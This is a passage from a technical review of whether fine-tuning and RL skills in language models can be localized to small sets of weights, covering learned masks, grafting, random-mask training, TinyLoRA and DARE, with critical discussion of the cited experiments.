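Testing weights individually requires a separate evaluation for each one, which is impractical for millions of weights, so researchers usually revert or ablate groups such as attention heads, matrices or layers. Even then, the scores of single components do not determine what happens when several change together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out that fully accounting for $n$ components would require intervening on every subset, or $2^n$ evaluations. For 40 components, that is about a trillion evaluations.

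Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal improves a model, studying whole models rather than updates. Because there are too many combinations of heads to test them all, they made the usual compromise of searching a shortlist. They ablated each head alone, kept the ten best candidates, tried all pairs and triples among them, and tested the best combination on new questions. Removing at most three heads from SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. The search covers 165 pairs and triples, whereas a model with 672 heads, such as Llama-3.2-3B, has about 50 million triples. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the search may miss the best set, because a head that helps only in combination may never pass the first stage. Their result also means that the sign of an ablation score matters, because removing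 a component with a large effect may improve performance on the task.

The score also depends on the measure of performance. In Liao and colleagues' CLIP chart experiment, described earlier, reverting a group of attention updates left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average margin from 7.58 to 6.06. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The updates had therefore made the fine-tuned model's correct answers more secure, which accuracy alone does not show.

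### Learned masks

The remaining criterion trains the mask. Each weight receives a score $s_i$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. The model runs with the weights $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(s) \odot \Delta$, so each weight receives only part of its change. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the task loss while the values in $\Delta$ stay fixed, and at the end the scores are turned into zeros and ones. This takes hundreds or thousands of forward and backward passes and needs task data, but the resulting mask reflects how the changes interact.

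Learned masks are closely related to gradient scores. By the chain rule, the gradient for a mask score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \sigma'(s_i)\, g_i \Delta_i$$

If all scores start equal, the first step of plain gradient descent ranks the weights by $-g_i \Delta_i$, the first-order estimate of how much each change lowers the loss. Arora and colleagues prove a related result, that the expected first step of their own method matches a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because the gradient comes from a model that already contains some of the changes.

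Optimizer settings can also change the mask. When Arora and colleagues trained masks over neurons using Adam with its constant $\epsilon$ set to $10^{-2}$, the highest-ranked neurons included many that earlier work had shown to be important. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the ranking identified those neurons no better than chance. A very small $\epsilon$ makes Adam's first step depend only on the sign of each gradient, which discards the information about which neurons matter most.

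### Four weights and four criteria

A small linear model shows how much the criteria's selections can differ. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be independent inputs, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. The model's output is $a(0.1p) + bq + cr + d(2r)$, where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are its weights. The task is to add $0.5q$ to the pretrained output.

Suppose fine-tuning changes $a$ by 0.8, $b$ by 0.5, $c$ by 0.6 and $d$ by −0.3. The changes to $c$ and $d$ cancel, because they add $0.6r$ and $-0.6r$ to the output. The output therefore changes by $0.08p + 0.5q$, and the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0064. The Fisher scores in the table assume the model's output has random noise with variance 1.

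| Weight | Size of change | First-order score at the pretrained model | Fisher score | Loss added by reverting it | Loss after grafting it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0064 | 0.2564 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| $d$ | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Size of change selects $a$, which moved furthest, although the loss is almost flat in that direction and the change does slight harm. The Fisher score selects $d$ because its input is the largest. Reverting changes one at a time ranks $c$ and $d$ joint first, since undoing either change leaves the effect of the other uncancelled. The first-order score selects $b$ if we compute the gradient at the pretrained model. At the fine-tuned model, the gradients for $b$, $c$ and $d$ are zero, so the score selects $a$.

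If we choose a two-weight mask by reverting one weight at a time, we select $c$ and $d$. Grafting that pair leaves the loss at 0.25, its value before fine-tuning. Learning a one-weight mask would select $b$, which brings the loss to zero on its own. But grafting $b$, $c$ and $d$ together also brings the loss to zero, so even in this example the task does not determine a unique mask, and only a preference for small masks rules out the larger one.

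### Grafting in RoBERTa

The best-known learned masks are those with which Panigrahi and colleagues introduced skill localization in 2023. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model by current standards, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They kept the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) fixed, which left about 85 million weights to train. They then looked for a mask $m$ with at most $k$ ones that minimizes the task loss of the grafted model:

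$$\min_{m} \; L(\theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot \Delta)$$

The search starts from a base mask $m_0$, which marks the 0.001 percent of weights that moved most, or about 850 weights. The learned scores determine where the final mask departs from it:

$$m = m_0 \odot (1 - \sigma(s)) + (1 - m_0) \odot \sigma(s)$$

At the start $\sigma(s)$ is close to zero, so $m$ is almost equal to the base mask $m_0$. Raising a weight's score adds the weight to the mask if it was outside $m_0$ and removes it if it was inside. Panigrahi and colleagues ran 100 steps with a learning rate of $10^7$. The updates are smaller than this rate suggests, because $\sigma'(s)$ is also close to zero at the start and shrinks every gradient.

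The final masks contained at most 0.01 percent of the weights, fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models reached at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy (or F1, a related score) on all 12 tasks with results. Average accuracy fell from 92.0 to 91.3 percent on tasks with one sentence as input, and the average score fell from 84.3 to 80.9 on tasks with two. With 64 examples per class, the grafted models met the 95 percent threshold on ten of the 13 tasks. GPT-2 small needed larger masks, containing 0.05 percent of its weights.

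Recovering 95 percent of the accuracy means recovering less than 95 percent of what fine-tuning added, because RoBERTa already scores well above zero before fine-tuning. If the gain is measured from the score of a tiny random graft, the learned grafts recovered all of it on a sentiment task but 88 percent on a paraphrase task.

At this size, the weights that moved most made a much worse graft than the learned mask, and random weights were worse still. The bias-only grafts mentioned earlier also failed, even though they had about ten times as many weights as the learned masks. So within this update, it matters which changes the graft includes, not just how many.

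The optimizer also affects whether a sparse graft can be found. Panigrahi and colleagues used SGD for most of their experiments. When they fine-tuned with AdamW on single tasks, the model reached similar accuracy but contained no sparse graft that worked well. Sparse grafts reappeared when they added an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to $\sum_i |\Delta_i|$.

A likely reason is that SGD concentrates changes in the weights that affect the task most, whereas AdamW spreads them more evenly, so each weight may contribute only a little. The L1 penalty then favors dropping the changes that contribute little. If this explanation is right, whether a skill can be summarized by a few thousand changes depends on the training procedure rather than on the skill. This also limits what the 2023 result implies for current language models, since most of them are trained with Adam or AdamW.

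### Different criteria on the same update

In their appendix, Panigrahi and colleagues compare learned, Fisher and random masks of equal size on the same fine-tuned models. They compute the Fisher scores at the pretrained model. The table gives each graft's accuracy in percent (F1 for paraphrase) and the Jaccard overlap between the learned and Fisher masks.

| Task | Mask size | Learned | Fisher | Random | Overlap |
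|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.01% | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 9.2% |
| | 1% | 92.3 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 1.9% |
| News topic (AG News) | 0.01% | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 7.6% |
| | 1% | 91.0 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 1.1% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 0.01% | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 8.1% |
| | 1% | 86.5 | 78.9 | 50.7 | 1.9% |
| Paraphrase (QQP) | 0.01% | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 11.4% |
| | 1% | 78.7 | 75.9 | 51.8 | 2.3% |

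At the smaller size, the learned mask is clearly better on three of the four tasks. The overlap is low but above the roughly 0.005 percent expected from two random masks of that size, so both criteria tend to select some of the same weights. At the larger size, chance overlap is about 0.5 percent and the masks are close to unrelated.

The sentiment task is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of localization. With 1 percent of the weights, the two grafts score 92.3 and 91.6 percent, against 92.3 for the fine-tuned model, although fewer than one in twenty of the weights in each mask are also in the other. Either mask alone could have been mistaken for the location of the skill. Random masks of the same size do much worse, so the choice of weights matters, but more than one choice works. The topic task is easier to reconcile with localization because the Fisher graft stays far below the learned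 one, though the Fisher graft's results at 1 percent vary widely between runs.

Arora and colleagues compared two selection criteria, a learned mask and a version of integrated gradients, on a newer update, the difference between a base Llama model with 8 billion weights and its instruction-tuned version. With each criterion, they reverted 1 percent of the weights to their base values to try to remove one behaviour that instruction tuning had added while keeping the model's other abilities. The learned mask removed the behaviour more completely and lowered an instruction-following score only from 74.7 to 71.7, whereas the gradient-based selection lowered it to 47.5.

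They conclude that the mask identifies a causal and localized part of the update. The comparison supports the claim that the learned mask separates the behaviour from other abilities better than the gradient score does. It does not rule out that another 1 percent would do as well, and they do not report how much the two selections overlap.

The same paper shows that criteria can disagree sharply about one component. On a task where GPT-2 must name the right person in a sentence, learned masks ranked one attention head high. Integrated gradients ranked it among the lowest, as did replacing each component's activation in turn and measuring the effect. This result concerns activations rather than an update, but a researcher with only one of these rankings could not tell that the methods disagree.

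### Does a learned mask find a skill or build one?

A learned mask is itself trained on the task, so the search may create a skill by choosing a useful combination of changes, rather than uncover one that the selected changes already contained.

The size of the search space makes this plausible. There are about $2^{125{,}000}$ ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the choice of mask can encode about 125,000 bits. The labels in a two-class task with 4,096 examples per class contain at most 8,192 bits. The mask could in principle store all the labels fifteen times over, even if the values in $\Delta$ had nothing to do with the task.

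Selecting which weights to keep can make a random network perform a task well above chance, without training the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used masks to set some of a random network's weights to zero. With a well-chosen mask, which they called a supermask, the network classified handwritten digits far better than the 10 percent expected by chance. To find better supermasks, they kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn the probability with which each weight was included on a pass. This gave 65.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

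Ramanujan and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, improved the search by removing the random sampling. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), they found a subnetwork of a random ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network, on the large image dataset ImageNet. The random weights contained no information about photographs, so any such information in the masked network came from the search, which selected one of the enormous number of subnetworks already present in the random network.

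Pretrained language models offer a closer parallel. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) learned masks for several models, including RoBERTa. Each mask kept some pretrained weights and set the others to zero. The masked models performed comparably to fine-tuned ones on eleven language tasks. The method used no fine-tuned values, so the masks cannot have located a fine-tuning update.

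Grafting can reasonably be defended on the grounds that its search was short and started from the weights that moved most. Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the starting mask agrees with the final one in many positions. However, the starting mask had only about 850 weights, so if the final mask was close to its limit of 8,500, the search added about nine tenths of the final mask's weights.

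The grafted models also agreed closely with the fine-tuned ones, giving the same answer on 95.2 percent of test examples in one-sentence tasks and 88.9 percent in two-sentence tasks. On the sentiment task, they agreed on 95.3 percent of examples, compared with the roughly 86 percent expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors. But separately trained models also tend to fail on the same difficult examples, so the right comparison is the agreement between two independent fine-tuning runs.

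The search's failures with AdamW updates are stronger evidence that the values in $\Delta$ matter. If the search could build a skill from any collection of changes, it should have succeeded with those updates too. This doesn't settle whether the exact positions of the values matter, or whether SGD simply produces a few changes large enough for a search to work with.

Memorized labels are unlikely to explain the results, because Panigrahi and colleagues found that the grafted models were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on training examples than on test examples. But a supermask can also work on new examples, so good test performance does not show whether the selection rule found an existing subnetwork or built a new one.

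The grafted models behave differently from the fine-tuned ones in some respects. After fine-tuning on the question-answering task, the full model scored 62.1 percent on a different sentence-comparison task, SNLI, and the graft scored 80.1. The graft's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that grafting captures the core skill and leaves out what the model learned about quirks of its training data. They may be right, but the result would also make sense if the search had assembled a somewhat different solution, since its objective rewards low task loss, not similarity to the fine-tuned model.

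### Controls that would separate the two

The most direct control would run the same search on a shuffled update. Shuffling would rearrange the values of $\Delta$ at random within each matrix, preserving their sizes but destroying any match between a change and its position. The search would use the same data, mask size and number of steps. If the shuffled update produced a graft with 90 percent accuracy on the sentiment task, most of the skill would be coming from the search. If accuracy stayed near the 78 percent of a random mask, the original positions would carry information that the search cannot supply by itself. Panigrahi and colleagues compare their learned masks with random masks, but they did not optimize the random masks, so their comparison tests a different point.

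A related control replaces the update with noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) does this when it measures how fine-tuning alters a weight matrix. It adds a matrix of random Gaussian numbers $G$, scaled to the size of the real update:

$$W + G \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert G \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Running a mask search on a random update, which contains no training, would show how much skill can come from selection alone.

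Researchers could also repeat the search on the real update, excluding every weight in the first mask. If a second mask worked equally well, the first would be one of multiple sufficient sets, regardless of which process produced it.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) offers a fair way to compare selection criteria. It selects groups of neurons with eight scoring rules, then puts each selection, along with shuffled groups as a baseline, through the same three intervention tests with the same thresholds. It studies neurons in a finished model, but the design would also work for fine-tuning updates.

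Liao and colleagues come closest to such a baseline for an update. They compared the attention value and output weights with ten random subsets of the same update, matched for the number of weights in each layer. Retaining the changes to the attention weights recovered 48 to 82 percent of the improvement in loss across five settings, and did better than every random subset. The random subsets still recovered 26 to 61 percent, but they contained a sizeable share of the weights, unlike the tiny masks in RoBERTa. The comparison also did not match the total size of the retained changes, so part of the attention weights' advantage could come from larger changes rather than better-placed ones.

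## Random masks and random subspaces that train as well as selected ones

A graft reuses values that fine-tuning has already found, and random grafts do badly. The choice of weights matters less in masked training, because training can find new values for whichever weights the mask allows to change. If random masks work as well as selected ones, the model can learn the skill by changing the selected weights, but those particular weights aren't necessary.

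### Retraining only the changed weights

The strongest evidence for a special subnetwork comes from an experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues. They completed a full RL run and marked every weight that had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for every unmarked weight. They did this with DPO on an 8-billion-weight Tulu model and with PRIME on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model.

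The retrained models scored slightly higher than the fully trained ones. The average over five reasoning tests rose from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 69.8 to 72.2 percent for PRIME. The second gain is 12 problems and could be chance. The weights also nearly matched. At a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, 94.0 percent of them were equal in the retrained and fully trained DPO models, and 90.5 percent in the two PRIME models. At $10^{-4}$, all of them were equal in both pairs. Retraining thus nearly reproduced the fully trained model, whereas a winning lottery ticket only has to match the full network's accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the weights outside the subnetwork play little role in the optimization.

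These percentages include the weights outside the mask, which agree by construction because the full run left them at their starting values and the masked run froze them there. In the released models, 81.4 percent of the weights for DPO and 77.0 percent for PRIME are within $10^{-5}$ of the starting model. If the runs in this experiment were about as sparse, only about 68 percent of the weights that changed ended at the same value in the full and masked DPO runs, and about 59 percent in the PRIME runs.

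The match at the looser tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is even harder to interpret. Both runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move that far. If the steps went in random directions, it would typically need about 40,000. The starting model might therefore match the fully trained one in nearly all its weights at this tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report that comparison. Without it, a match of 100 percent is weak evidence that the two runs learned the same thing.

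Rounding could explain the close match at the stricter tolerance. The model computes with BF16 weights, and in the first run rounding had already kept most changes outside the mask from reaching them. Freezing the weights outside the mask therefore barely alters the model that writes the answers and produces the gradients, so the second run should closely follow the first whether or not the weights inside the mask have a special function.

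The experiment does not include a random mask of equal size as a control. If training a random fifth of the weights worked equally well, the changed weights would be sufficient for learning the task but no better suited to it than a random set of the same size.

### Twenty random masks

Adewuyi and colleagues tested much smaller random masks. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems and, for one version of the smaller model, on sorting lists of names. They trained only a random 1 percent of the entries in each weight matrix. The other 99 percent stayed frozen at their pretrained values, but the model still used them to compute its answers.

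Adewuyi and colleagues trained with 20 different masks, and nearly all the runs matched or exceeded the accuracy of full training. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, as expected by chance for masks of this size. Their explanation, which they call the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, is that a pretrained model contains many sparse subnetworks that RL can train successfully, so a random choice is likely to find one.

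Adewuyi and colleagues count all 20 runs as successes. If they are right, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of all random 1 percent masks would succeed in the same setting. If we divided a model's weights at random into 100 non-overlapping masks, each would be a random 1 percent mask, so we should expect at least 86 of them to be able to learn the task on their own.

With five masks tested at each size, training between 0.05 and 1 percent of the weights matched full training, exceeded it or fell slightly short. Accuracy dropped sharply when only about 0.01 percent were trained, which is 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Performance also broke down during training more often in masked runs than in full ones.

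The experiments are small by current standards. The runs lasted 100 or 150 steps, and longer or more varied training might need more trainable weights. Models with equal accuracy may also solve the problems in different ways.

### Why the learning rate has to rise

Random masks work only if the learning rate is much higher than in full training. Adewuyi and colleagues raised it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the 1 percent masks. A short calculation shows why a factor of 100 is about right.

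Let $g$ be the gradient and let the optimizer take the step $-\eta u$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, the step lowers the loss by

$$\eta \sum_i g_i u_i$$

A random mask that keeps a share $p$ of the weights also keeps, on average, a share $p$ of the terms in this sum, so each step gives only $p$ times the improvement. Dividing the learning rate by $p$ restores the full improvement, so a 1 percent mask needs a rate 100 times higher. The argument applies to both Adam and SGD because both compute $u_i$ for each weight separately.

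The table compares this prediction with the rates that Adewuyi and colleagues used.

| Share of weights trained | Predicted rate | Rate used, 0.5B models | Rate used, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| 1% | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 0.5% | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| 0.1% | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| 0.05% | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
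| 0.01% | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 0.001% | $10^{-1}$ | $5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ |

The prediction holds to within a factor of two down to 0.05 percent. At 0.01 percent, where accuracy drops, the rates used were 2.5 to 10 times lower than predicted, and at 0.001 percent they were 10 to 20 times lower.

Curvature probably sets this limit. If $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss for weight $i$, and we ignore interactions between weights, a full step also adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \sum_i h_i u_i^2$ to the loss. Masking multiplies the sum by $p$, but dividing the learning rate by $p$ multiplies $\eta^2$ by $1/p^2$. This increase in loss therefore grows by a factor of $1/p$, while the first-order gain stays the same. It is 100 times larger at 1 percent and 10,000 times larger at 0.01 percent. At some point the steps needed for normal progress become so large that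 the increase outweighs the gain, which would explain both the collapses and the drop in accuracy. A step of $10^{-3}$ is already 5 to 10 percent of the size of a typical weight.

The same calculation helps explain how selected masks differ from random ones. Adewuyi (2025), in *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, trained one small model on the name-sorting task with a Fisher mask of the most sensitive 1 percent of weights, and with three random masks of the same size. All four masks matched full training, and the Fisher mask overlapped with the random ones by only about 0.5 percent. But the Fisher mask used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while the random masks used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$.

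If the Fisher mask kept about a fifth of the first-order gain, a learning rate five times that of full training would be enough to compensate. The Fisher weights may also be so sensitive that a higher rate would destabilize training. Either way, they needed smaller changes than random weights to produce the same improvement, but the model could learn the task without them.

Comparing masks at a single learning rate can therefore mislead. At the rate that suits the Fisher mask, a random mask would train slowly, and an experimenter might conclude that only the Fisher weights can be trained to do the task.

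### The low-rank explanation

Adewuyi and colleagues explain why so many masks work by arguing that only a few directions in weight space matter. In RL, each step makes only a small change to the model's output probabilities. We can measure that change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small update $\delta$ to all the weights, it is approximately

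$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta$$

Here $F$ is the full Fisher matrix, whose diagonal entries are the Fisher scores $F_i$. Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how much a step in that direction changes the output.

The argument depends on three assumptions: nearly all the sensitivity lies in $r$ directions, where $r$ is far smaller than the number of weights; each of these directions spreads over many weights, without depending heavily on any one of them; and the steps are small enough for the approximation to hold. A masked update then has to satisfy only $r$ equations, one for each important direction, to reproduce the useful part of a full update. Each of the $k$ trainable weights is an unknown, so if $k$ is much larger than $r$, the equations have many solutions for almost any mask.

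For example, suppose a million weights affect the output only through their sum, so only one direction matters, and the task requires the sum to rise by 1. Full training can raise every weight by one millionth. Training any 10,000 of them can produce the same sum by raising each by one ten-thousandth. Each trained weight then moves 100 times as far as in full training, and the learning rates differ by the same factor.

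The assumptions are less well supported than they appear in the argument. Adewuyi and colleagues estimate $r$ at about 44 for the sorting task by saving one gradient at each of 150 training steps and counting the directions that account for most of their variation. But 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions, even if more matter. Each gradient is also a reward-weighted average over a batch, whereas the Fisher matrix depends on gradients for individual answers. Averaging can hide directions to which the output is sensitive.

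The estimate doesn't predict where masks fail either. In the model where the rank was measured, accuracy dropped at about 49,000 random weights, roughly 1,100 times $r$. If 44 directions were enough, a few thousand weights might be expected to suffice. The growing effect of curvature explains the failure more directly.

They assume that the important directions spread over many weights but do not measure this, and they acknowledge that it is hard to verify. The success of random masks is some evidence for a weaker version of this assumption. If a direction depended on a few dozen weights, a 1 percent mask would usually miss most of them, whereas if it depended on thousands, the mask would still include enough of them for training to work.

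The assumption of small steps is harder to justify when the learning rate rises a hundredfold or more. The proof that the other directions do not matter also contains an error. It uses the average of the remaining eigenvalues as an upper bound on the largest of them, but the largest can't be smaller than the average. This error does not invalidate the basic idea, but the proof does not rule out some moderately important directions outside the chosen $r$.

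The low-rank account may well be broadly right, but its dependence on RL is less clear. Random masks also work in supervised fine-tuning, which does not keep the model's output close to its starting point in the same way.

### From intrinsic dimension to 13 parameters

The idea that a random part of weight space is enough for training is older than RL on language models. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks inside random subspaces. They fixed the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$, and trained only a short list of numbers $z$:

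$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

They defined a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest length of $z$ at which the network reaches about 90 percent of its full-training performance. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan et al., 2020) applied the method to language models. RoBERTa reached 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance on a paraphrase task with 200 trained numbers.

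A random mask is a special case of this method in which each number in $z$ controls one weight. With a dense $P$, each number changes every weight, so the update lies in a low-dimensional subspace but has hardly any zeros. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore no reason to expect a sparse update, and a small number of trained parameters doesn't identify a small set of weights.

Xu and Zhang (2024) applied random masks to supervised fine-tuning in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Adewuyi and colleagues report that this method matched full fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks while training only 0.001 percent of the weights, and that it also needed higher learning rates. That is a tenth of the share at which performance declined in the RL runs. Random selection works less well when the other weights are removed. In lottery-ticket experiments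 on vision networks, random sparse subnetworks performed worse than those found by careful pruning.

Recent experiments have reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA. It builds on LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. To a matrix $W$, TinyLoRA adds the correction

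$$U \Sigma R V^\top, \quad \text{with } R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The singular value decomposition of $W$ splits it into patterns ranked by strength, and $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ contain only the strongest ones. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. In the extreme case, one number controls the correction to every attention and MLP matrix in the model.

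Training 13 parameters with RL raised a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 percent. On six mathematics benchmarks, full training raised the average score from 40.3 to 55.2. Training 13 parameters raised it to 50.1, about two thirds of that gain, and training 196 raised it to 53.2, or 87 percent of the gain.

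Thirteen numbers in BF16 take up 26 bytes. That is too little to contain a procedure for solving word problems, so nearly all of the ability must come from the pretrained model that the update adjusts. Some of the gain may come from how the model presents its answers. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 76 percent on GSM8K in one set-up and 88.2 percent in another, so the prompt or the method of extracting answers can change the score by many points. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which might explain why they needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models.

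The training method matters too. With SFT, the same model reached only 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every token of the example answers, including details that don't affect correctness, while RL uses only a score for each answer. The size of the smallest update that performs well therefore depends on the base model and the training method as well as on the skill.

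Such small updates can be trained without a gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, trained TinyLoRA with Bayesian optimization, which tries some values, fits a statistical model to their scores, and uses that model to choose what to try next. With up to four trained parameters, this method matched or exceeded the gains from GRPO across ten models from four families. A random subspace of one to four dimensions can therefore contain improvements that a search finds by testing accuracy alone. However, the subspace is only partly random, because TinyLoRA keeps each correction within the strongest patterns of the matrix it corrects.

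TinyLoRA's result fits poorly with the view of Zhu and colleagues that RL learns by avoiding the strongest patterns of the pretrained matrices. RL may avoid these patterns when it can change every weight, but TinyLoRA restricts it to them and still obtains much of the gain. The directions that RL changes when unrestricted may therefore not be the only ones it can use to improve the model.

### Where selected masks do better

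Zhu and colleagues found that some masks train better than others. They used RL to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, restricting training to masks computed from the pretrained weights alone. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. As before, "principal" weights are those that dominate each matrix's strongest patterns.

| Weights trained | Share | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
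|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The principal mask did worst at both points. The non-principal mask is the fairest comparison because it has the same number of weights, and it scored about 1.5 points higher. The random mask also beat the principal mask, but it trained 50% more weights, so that result doesn't show that principal weights are worse than random ones. The random mask did no better than the smaller non-principal mask.

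A selected mask of the same size, containing the non-principal and small weights, beat the random mask by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 after 500. Nearly all of the lead at 500 steps comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the selected mask scored 40.3 and the random mask 34.7. The random mask was slightly ahead on another of the four benchmarks. Each mask was trained only once, so the gap could be partly luck.

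Rounding may also favour the masks with small weights. Zhu and colleagues' standard learning rate is $10^{-6}$, at which BF16 hides more changes to large weights than to small ones. If every mask used that rate, a mask of mostly large weights would learn more slowly even if those weights were just as useful. The probabilities of the model with the principal mask did move from their starting values more slowly than those of the other models. Repeating the experiment in FP32, or with a learning rate tuned for each mask, would show whether the principal weights are unsuitable or only slower to train.

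The arrangement of the trainable weights can also matter. When Adewuyi and colleagues trained only the first or last layer, the models did worse than with a random 1 percent mask. A random mask includes weights from every matrix, so training can slightly adjust every stage of the computation instead of just one. The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis therefore applies to scattered masks, not to every sufficiently large set of weights.

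The clearest case for selection comes from teaching models languages they know poorly. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that are active mainly in one or a few of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They then trained only the weights into and out of these neurons, between 0.2 and 1 percent of the model, on text in the target language. As a control, they trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons at the same learning rate.

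The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights are averages over the 12 languages. The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other scores are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Before training | Random neurons | Language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (FLORES) | 28.8 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 11.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
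| Translation into English (OPUS) | 19.6 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Translation from English (OPUS) | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General abilities | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

Training the language neurons gave an average score of 33.0 across the six target-language tests, while training random neurons gave 29.9, barely above the 29.6 the model scored before this training. The gap varied by task. In translation, training random neurons produced at least 84 percent of the gain from training language neurons, and did slightly better on one test. In reading comprehension and topic classification, random neurons fell behind because training them made the model worse than before.

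This fits the way Gurgurov and colleagues chose the neurons. A neuron that is mostly inactive on English text adds little to the model's output on that text, so changing its weights should do little harm to English abilities. A random neuron is more likely to take part in other tasks. The selection identifies weights that fine-tuning can change safely, which is useful even if training other weights could also teach the model the language.

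The control does not show why the selected neurons are safer. Most of the language neurons are in the upper layers, whereas the random neurons were spread evenly over all layers. Random neurons with the same distribution over layers would show how much of the benefit comes from the individual neurons and how much from their depth. Adewuyi and colleagues expect random masks to cause more forgetting in RL too, but did not test this.

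### Learning a skill and keeping it

Suppose we train two copies of a model with two masks that have no weights in common, and both learn the task. In each copy, reverting the weights in its mask removes everything it learned, because training could change only those weights. Since the model can learn the skill in either set of weights, the pretrained model has no unique location for it. If most random masks work, the success of one particular mask is hardly evidence of localization.

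These results don't show where a model trained without a mask stores the skill. In the two-weight network, training either weight alone could have taught the network to double its input, but only one weight had changed in the saved model. An ordinary training run may likewise concentrate a skill in a few weights even though many others could have learned it. To find out, we have to intervene on that model's own update.

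*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, a method that resets a random share of a fine-tuned model's weights to their pretrained values. To compensate, it divides the remaining changes by $q$, the probability that each change is kept. Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90 percent of the changes made by SFT, and sometimes 99 percent, with little loss of performance. DARE involves no further training, so the model cannot move the skill to other weights.

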